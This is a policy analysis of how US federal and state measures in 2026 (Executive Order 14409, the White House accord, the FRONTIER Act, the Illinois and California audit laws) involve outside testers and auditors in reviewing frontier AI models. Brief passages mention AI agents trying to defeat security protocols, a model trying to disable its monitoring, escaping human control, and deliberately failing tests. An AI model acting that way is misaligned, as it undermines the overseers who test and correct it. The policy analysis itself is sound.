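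Days before the order, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. His proposal would have given the testers' evidence a formal role in the decision, which it did not have in June 2026. The testers could not clear Fable 5 for release, and nothing in the published account of the order suggests that Commerce had to consult them before acting.

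## Voluntary federal review and the White House commitments

Ten days before the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline, President Trump signed a separate order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. This review is voluntary, because no US statute requires a developer to get permission to launch a model. Officials set up a working arrangement for the reviews in August 2026, and in September six companies signed voluntary promises about their internal controls. Several bills in Congress would create binding duties, but none had become law by early December.

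### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. It applies to "covered frontier models", those whose skill at advanced cyber tasks crosses a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, consults other security officials and then decides which models qualify. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still in development.

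This trigger is better than most in one respect, because it depends on what a model can do rather than on its training compute or its developer's revenue. But it covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would fall outside it if the model was poor at hacking. Developers also can't check their own models against a threshold they can't see.

A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together for early access. Because 30 days is a maximum, access for a single weekend would also meet the terms. An earlier version of the order set the period at 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over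 concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness, and the final version had the shorter period.

The order doesn't name an agency to test the submitted models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to work out the details. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order attaches no consequence to a bad result, and the developer remains free to release the model. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

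Suppose a developer submits a coding model four weeks before its partners are due to get it, and on day 20 the government's testers find that it can take over the controls of a water utility. The developer could postpone the launch, add safeguards or go ahead on schedule. Even if it went ahead, the review might do some good, because the order tells agencies to help utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, and sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If the remaining eight days were enough, the utility might fix its systems before attackers could use the model.

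The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The proposal handles pressure from companies better than pressure from the government, since the centres work under contract to the NSA's parent department.

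The federation also wants NIST, the federal standards institute, to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none. A security firm that gets a powerful model weeks early as a trusted partner has a commercial advantage over its rivals, who currently can't find out how to qualify.

### The unpublished framework

By late July, officials were close to finishing the framework for these reviews. But Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that it was still unclear how the reviews would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. On 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to the final framework.

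The administration does not plan to publish it. Much of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing, as reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A covered model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the parameters private. It must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. That last condition could extend the review to biological weapons, which the June order's cyber benchmark would not cover. However, one of Nolan's sources said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

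Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and they want models as close to launch-ready as possible. The review does not appear to become more thorough as risk rises. A model is either covered or not, and the reported terms are the same for every covered model: up to 30 days in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. The unpublished text may set out more levels of review, but companies that weren't briefed can't plan for them.

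One unusually strict reported term would give the developer's own employees only limited access to the model during the review. For the month this lasts, the American framework would be stricter than the EU code, which lets developers rely on lighter checks while they use a model internally. Because the government wants a nearly finished model, engineers may have been using earlier versions for much longer than a month before the restriction begins.

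The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall such a model after its release. It also leaves out the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most, although a voluntary American review might not have reached them anyway. Some developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them.

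People on both sides of the debate over AI regulation have criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears burdensome regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to fail them on purpose, but it doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the steps that follow a bad result.

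Publishing the rules would not make the tests reliable. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing systems and of how the United States governs emerging risks. A 30-day review is open to both criticisms, because testers may miss an ability that takes specialists longer to bring out, and the June order sets out no next step if they do find one.

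### The government's civilian testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the part of NIST that tests AI models for the Commerce Department (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*). In August 2024, under its old name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements provided for testing and joint research, and left deployment decisions to the companies.

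Executive Order 14409 does not mention the centre. NIST's director advises on the design of the review but is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult about which models to cover. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would authorise the centre to develop voluntary standards and performance benchmarks, and would set up a separate testing programme that uses the national laboratories. The bill would not give the centre any power over model releases.

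Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, told Nolan that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The centre would be an obvious choice. An intelligence agency knows more about foreign hackers, but a civilian body can more easily publish its methods and explain its mistakes.

### One document with two names

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a document that news reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, analyses a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. These are almost certainly two names for one text. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Cato describes the same elements in the Joint Commitment.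 By its account, each company promises to do four things:

- Run "robust internal controls" that help it monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
- Empower an internal team to put those controls into practice.
- Have an external auditor evaluate how well it has kept the first two promises.
- Give an independent committee of its board oversight of the team and the auditor's reports.

The four promises are the same regardless of risk, whether a company's next model corrects spelling or can break into a power grid. The word "robust" could in principle require stronger controls for riskier models, but Cato points out that the document doesn't settle which agency or standard would determine what counts as robust.

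The auditor checks the company's procedures, not whether a particular model is safe to release. The company chooses its auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato sees this as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing and lets audits adapt as the technology changes. But a company can also choose an auditor who is easy to please. OpenAI linked its November assessments to the accord, but they don't include an audit, so they don't seem to fulfil this promise.

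Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said on 1 December that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure and by what standards. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The request is fair, although industry groups often ask for definitions when they want a delay. Without a shared standard, two auditors could examine the same controls and disagree completely about whether they were robust.

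Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it contains no legal penalties of its own. Cato describes one possible way to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it. Such a case would depend on the broken promise rather than the danger of the model. A signatory that released its model despite a critical audit could argue that it had done what it promised, and the approach would not cover developers that never signed.

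Cato is more worried that the companies accept duties under the document while the government accepts no limits on its response. A company can't tell whether a clean audit protects it from legal action, or whether officials might still use export controls against it as they did with Fable 5. Cato concludes that this leaves the executive wide latitude to punish AI companies with little justification.

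### Pressure to take part

The review under Executive Order 14409 is legally voluntary. But Section 3(c) only prevents officials from treating that part of the order as authority for a licence. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days later Commerce used one of them against Anthropic, imposing a licence requirement. Commerce's order was legally compatible with the executive order, even though the executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing.

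The government is also a large customer. TechTarget, a technology publisher, calls the review "voluntary on paper" and warns that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with federal contracts. A developer that sold $500 million a year of AI services to federal agencies would probably submit its model, even without being threatened, to avoid being the only supplier that refused.

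Companies have their own reasons to take part. They may learn about a flaw before attackers do, and they help choose the trusted partners. High participation would therefore not prove that the government had forced anyone. Better evidence would be what happened to a developer that declined the review, launched its model and tried to keep its contracts.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the June order as voluntary in form but notes that it builds "significant institutional architecture", including the classified benchmarks and the review window. A large closed developer with government customers will probably find it hard to refuse a test, though it could ignore the finding with little legal difficulty. If officials dislike the company's response, they can still use their other powers, and there is no published standard for when they will.

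### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would put some of this into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte calls the bill "risk-based" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but the bill's tiers depend on the developer's size.

The bill applies when a model is trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The duties below come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Revenue and spending are measured over the previous 36 months. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

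| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a government-licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

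A start-up that spent $300 million training a model above the threshold would need neither an auditor nor a verifier, even if its model were the most dangerous on the market. An official in the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the official to consider that developers are learning to train models more efficiently. That trend is a reason to lower the compute threshold, since dangerous models will need less computing power.

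Unlike the auditor, a verifier judges whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, and can see unredacted records at any time. A June draft would have required every large developer to retain a verifier licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The July bill limited this duty to very large developers and made a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing.

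A model meets the verifier's standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so the model passes. If another verifier puts the chance at 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion a year and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities well enough to choose reliably between 1% and 5%. The standard also permits more danger from a more useful model, even when some of the people who bear the risk don't share the benefits.

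The bill's incentives for verifiers are better designed. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified prove to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, which could offset some of the pressure to please the developer that hired them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

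A verifier that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but it can't stop a release itself. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only if the Secretary makes a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

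These orders would come with most of the protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary would have to give reasons, state the conditions for lifting the order and, unless the danger was too urgent, give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could perhaps avoid this limit by relying on another ground, since the regulation it cited against Fable 5 concerned foreign military intelligence.

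Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The criticism is sound. If a verifier finds that a company's monitoring misses half of all misuse, the danger may be serious but not imminent, in which case the emergency power would not apply.

### Rival bills and the position in December 2026

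The AI Kill Switch Act covers shutdowns and does not set up a general scheme of review. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. They had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a year earlier. That bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced system if they refused to join a Department of Energy testing programme. Neither the June order nor the September commitments make testing compulsory.

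On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She is also a sponsor of the Future of AI Innovation Act. Principles are easier to agree on than a bill, and the two Senate efforts would probably assign testing to different departments.

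The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan instead spent November rewriting the bill. Her new version would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

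She published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but any law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. At the panel on 1 December where Schruers spoke about audits, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

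## State audit laws that apply above a size threshold

Three states have passed their own laws on the most advanced AI models while Congress debates. California acted first, in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the third law on 6 July 2026, and it is the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois law identifies large developers by the computing power they use and their revenue, and it requires the same yearly audit of each one, however dangerous its models are.

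### Who counts as a large developer

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards this threshold, so a large company can't avoid the duties of a large frontier developer by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

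The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same two thresholds. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, much as under the Seoul commitments.

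New York's law adds little on outside review. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Illinois's audit requirement with the California and New York laws, which only require developers to describe their practices.

The Illinois audit will matter outside Illinois too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states and across the country.

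### What the Illinois auditor checks

A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Section 10 contains most of the safety duties. The developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer must not make false or misleading statements about those risks.

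The Act sets the same level of harm for a catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act. Its definition covers only harm to which the model contributes by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. In the report, the auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to apply them.

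The auditor does not have to judge whether the developer's framework is strict enough. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can guide a novice through 80% of the steps in making a pathogen, and its new model reaches 75%. The auditor can truthfully report that the developer followed its framework, even if most biosecurity experts would have set the limit at 40%. Even if the framework has several risk tiers, the audit duty is the same whichever tier a model reaches.

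Under the Act's independence rules, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including access to people with expertise in frontier model safety, and must disclose conflicts of interest in the report. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act sets no cooling-off period for people who move between the two.

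Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. This is good access for checking whether the developer followed its procedures, but the Act does not expressly entitle auditors to test the model themselves and sets no minimum time for the audit.

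Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. Both can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and other sensitive information. It must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows. Redactions make sense for the public copy but are harder to justify for the officials who enforce the law, especially since the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests.

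The Attorney General can sue a large developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Because $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, a developer may worry more about a bad audit report than about the fine.

### Whether an audit can delay a release

An Illinois audit cannot delay a model's release. The audit takes place once a year, regardless of the developer's launch schedule, and the Act does not make deployment depend on the result. The developer can publish its report on a new model on launch day.

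On the ladder of outside involvement, Section 18 counts as notice, although it looks more like a licence. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid to the agency. The statement mainly covers the company's ownership, office locations and contacts. It contains nothing about what the model can do, and the Act gives the agency no ground for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that does not file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

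The framework gives outsiders a little more influence. If a developer promises there to hold back a model until outside experts have tested the safeguards, breaking that promise violates the Act. Suppose the developer skips the test and launches in March 2028. An auditor discovers this in November, and the public reads about it in December, after nine months of use. The Attorney General can seek a penalty, but the Act does not provide for an order to withdraw the model. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against making such a firm promise.

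### Two developers under the Illinois rule

A software company that earns $4 billion a year might train a translation model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The model could also summarise documents and answer simple questions, but it would be useless for hacking and provide less information about chemistry than a school textbook. The company would still have to write a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and pay for an annual audit. The auditor would probably confirm the company's finding that the model poses very little risk.

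A start-up with 30 employees that earns $20 million a year could use investors' money to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and specialise it in laboratory biology. Even if the model could guide a novice through the hardest steps in making a contagious pathogen, the start-up would not need a framework or an audit, because it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. When it released the model, it would have to publish facts such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on those uses, but it would not have to publish a risk assessment.

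If the start-up had used a more efficient method that needed only 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act would not apply to its model at all, although the model would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

| Duty in Illinois from 2028 | Large company, translation model | Start-up, biology model above the compute threshold | Start-up, biology model below the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
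| Publish basic facts about the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Yes | No | No |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | No | No |

The start-up's duties are also harder to enforce, because the Act's civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers.

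If the start-up succeeded, the audit rule would apply to it, but only after a delay. If it launched the biology model in January 2029 and earned $3 billion that year, it would qualify as a large developer on 1 January 2030, and the audit duty would begin 90 days later. By then customers would have had the model for 15 months.

### Reasons for using compute and revenue

Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that supporters of the Illinois bill wanted to focus on the most capable models without imposing heavy paperwork on every basic chatbot and office tool. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

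Compute suits the first aim fairly well because the most capable models have usually taken the most computing power to train. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The California Legislature specified that the definitions should be simple, let developers determine before training whether the law will cover them, and let outsiders verify the answer. Compute and revenue do well on all three criteria. A capability test is less useful for determining coverage before training because the model does not exist yet.

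Revenue indicates which companies can afford the duties. At Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate of $600,000, a basic audit would cost about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 3% for the hypothetical start-up. The threshold also spares young companies from building a compliance department before they have a product to sell.

One objection is that neither number measures danger. SB 53 builds on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the governor's request. The report itself questions general measures of company size. It describes compute as the most attractive measure of cost, but one that works best in combination with others. It describes thresholds based on a model's risk evaluations or real-world effects as promising but harder to apply.

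In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might then be needed. This is a fair reason to start with the largest companies, as long as someone notices when those risks emerge. Small companies below the compute threshold don't have to report anything under these laws, so an accident could well be the first sign of danger from their models.

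An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer to keep up with technology, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025). The final law uses a slower process, in which the technology department recommends changes that take effect only if legislators enact them. This gives developers more certainty about who is covered, but it leaves California without a fast way to bring in a small developer with an unusually dangerous model. The European Commission can do so by designating a model below the EU's compute threshold.

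Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when a law requires an assessment. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, sees a similar danger in voluntary testing, which companies can stage to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both are probably right. A company that would never have invited an auditor will learn something from a compulsory audit, but if the audit only checks compliance, nobody has much reason to look for dangers the framework missed.

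### Room for risk in how states apply the laws

State agencies can still consider risk when applying a law with fixed thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an attempt to collect evidence about AI risks before choosing stricter rules. The law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, while the government checks their claims.

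They identify several choices that California still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and which incident reports officials should examine first. Each could depend partly on risk. Officials could accept a few pages from the translation company but expect a company whose model is close to helping make a pathogen to describe its customer checks, monitoring and protection against theft in detail. If officials receive a report that a model tried to disable its monitoring, they could investigate it the same day and leave a minor incident for later.

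This flexibility would let officials demand a better framework from a large developer that the law already covers, but they could not require one from the start-up unless the legislature changed the threshold. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do not see SB 53 as the final form of regulation, and they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

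### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about the people who would do such checking. SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for these organisations and procedures for suspending them.

A verification organisation would need to show that it can assess the risks of an AI system and has enough technical expertise. It could accept payment at market rates from the company it examines, but not payment that depends on the outcome. It would also need to have no operational or management dependence on the company. This wording closely resembles the EU code's definition of an independent evaluator. Each year it would report to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding changes and any changes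 to its application.

SB 813 expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or releasing a model. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. One possible incentive for developers is that if someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider an audit done under the law's standards, although the audit does not settle the case.

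The law also specifies less about AI systems themselves than an earlier draft did. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that draft would have created a commission to write minimum standards based on California law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the minimum. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own tests and methods instead. This lets auditors adopt better tests quickly but, like the White House accord, leaves them without a shared standard.

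AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI rules must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Without that gap, an auditor could give a company a lenient report and start working there days later.

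The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. At a hearing described by Citizen Portal, its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a registry would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses could not function without audited financial statements.

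Ellerveld's comparison with financial auditing supports both sides. Investors do rely on auditors, but those auditors work from detailed accounting rules, and AI has nothing comparable yet. California's long lead time gives it a chance to develop such rules. Illinois has less time, because its compulsory audits begin on the same day that California's criteria for verification organisations are due. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any specific to AI.

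### The November recommendations

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agency to speed up both laws and convene a group of experts. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that tried to defeat companies' security protocols. The experts had two months to consider stronger rules. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), one idea was to require frontier companies to embed a verification organisation in their laboratories for regular audits and evaluations. Another was to have such organisations verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

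The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in mid-November, recommends going well beyond the Illinois audit. The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, adds that licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models continuously with sufficient access to them, and give regulators their unredacted findings.

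These recommendations address two weaknesses of the Illinois Act. A state standard would let a reviewer criticise a lenient framework, and regulators would see the material that developers may redact in Illinois. The published summaries include a recommendation for continuing assessment but do not mention the on-site evaluators whom Newsom had asked the group to consider.

It is also unclear who the rules would cover. The governor's office describes baseline standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. If the rules covered everyone, they would apply to the biology start-up, but also to a company with a harmless homework app. A law would need another way to separate the two, such as an initial capability test, with more thorough testing if a model shows dangerous skills.

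State officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Anthropic had no such assurances when Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June. The summaries don't specify whether a model must pass its independent tests before an ordinary launch. If it must, the scheme would amount to authorisation. If the developer only has to allow the tests, it could launch after a bad result unless the danger was serious enough for a shutdown.

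According to a CalMatters story that the Long Beach Post republished, the experts suggested that California could license verification organisations and withdraw the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The state could also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. A less convincing idea is to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. The surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough audit than to that of a quick one, although public access to computing power may be a good cause.

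None of this is law yet. California's legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In a Carnegie survey in the spring, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models.

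## Tiered and uniform obligations compared

California's legislators now have to decide whether to apply the same checks to all developers of advanced models or make the checks stricter as the danger increases. The eight cases below differ on this question.

| Case | What triggers outside involvement | Outside party | Depth | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU drafts, from November 2024 | Systemic risk; in the first draft, more scrutiny at higher tiers, which the developer defines | Independent experts, possibly the AI Office | Tests before release; in the first draft, outside review of the report at higher tiers | The first draft mentions authorisation but does not require it |
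| Final EU code, July 2025 | Each systemic risk, unless the model is similar to a safe one or no evaluator is available | An evaluator the developer chooses | Access to internals "as appropriate"; 20 business days as an example | The developer decides; the Commission can restrict the model later |
| Devices, industrial controls and aircraft | Device class, safety integrity level or severity of failure | A regulator, its delegates or an independent assessor | Mostly grows with the tier | Permission for most devices above class I and for airliners; a recommendation for industrial controls |
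| Proposed hazard and assurance levels | Assessed risk, hazard level or closeness to the frontier | A licensing authority, federal examiners or private auditors | From a few weeks of queries to continuous full access | From a licence to a report for the board |
| Company frameworks | The company's own judgement, sometimes its own tier | Evaluators the company picks | Varies with each agreement | The company decides |
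| Fable 5 order, June 2026 | A reported way around the safeguards; no published threshold | The Commerce Department | Unknown | A licence requirement that took the model offline |
| Federal review and White House accord, 2026 | A classified cyber threshold for the review; a signature for the accord | Officials for the review; an auditor the company chooses for the accord | Up to 30 days with the model; an audit of internal controls | None over a release |
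| State audit laws | In Illinois, compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and revenue above $500 million | An auditor the developer hires | Documents; no express right to test the model | Fines for skipping the audit; none over a release |

The triggers that outsiders can easily check, such as compute and revenue, are poor measures of danger. In AI, most triggers that track danger more closely are either controlled by the developer, as in the company frameworks, or secret, as in the federal review. The FDA's device classes avoid both problems because they are public and the agency assigns them.

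External oversight of AI rarely combines deep access with the power to block or withdraw a model. METR's team at Anthropic has nearly the same access as the company's own risk assessors but cannot delay a launch, while the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline without giving its reasons. The FDA's rules require outside permission for the most dangerous tier, but no standing AI rule does. The uniform duties in Illinois and the White House accord are no stronger, since neither gives an auditor power over a release.

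### The circularity problem

Tiered rules require outside review for the riskiest models, but it often takes outside reviewers to find out how risky a model is. Suppose a rule requires outside review of any model that can complete half the steps in a simulated attack on a power company. The developer's staff find that a model completes 30%, which is below the threshold, so nobody hires outside specialists. Given a month to build tools around the model, those specialists would have measured 70%.

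Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors' access should match the risks "believed (pre-audit)" to come from a company's systems. But before an audit, that belief depends largely on what the company has found and chosen to share.

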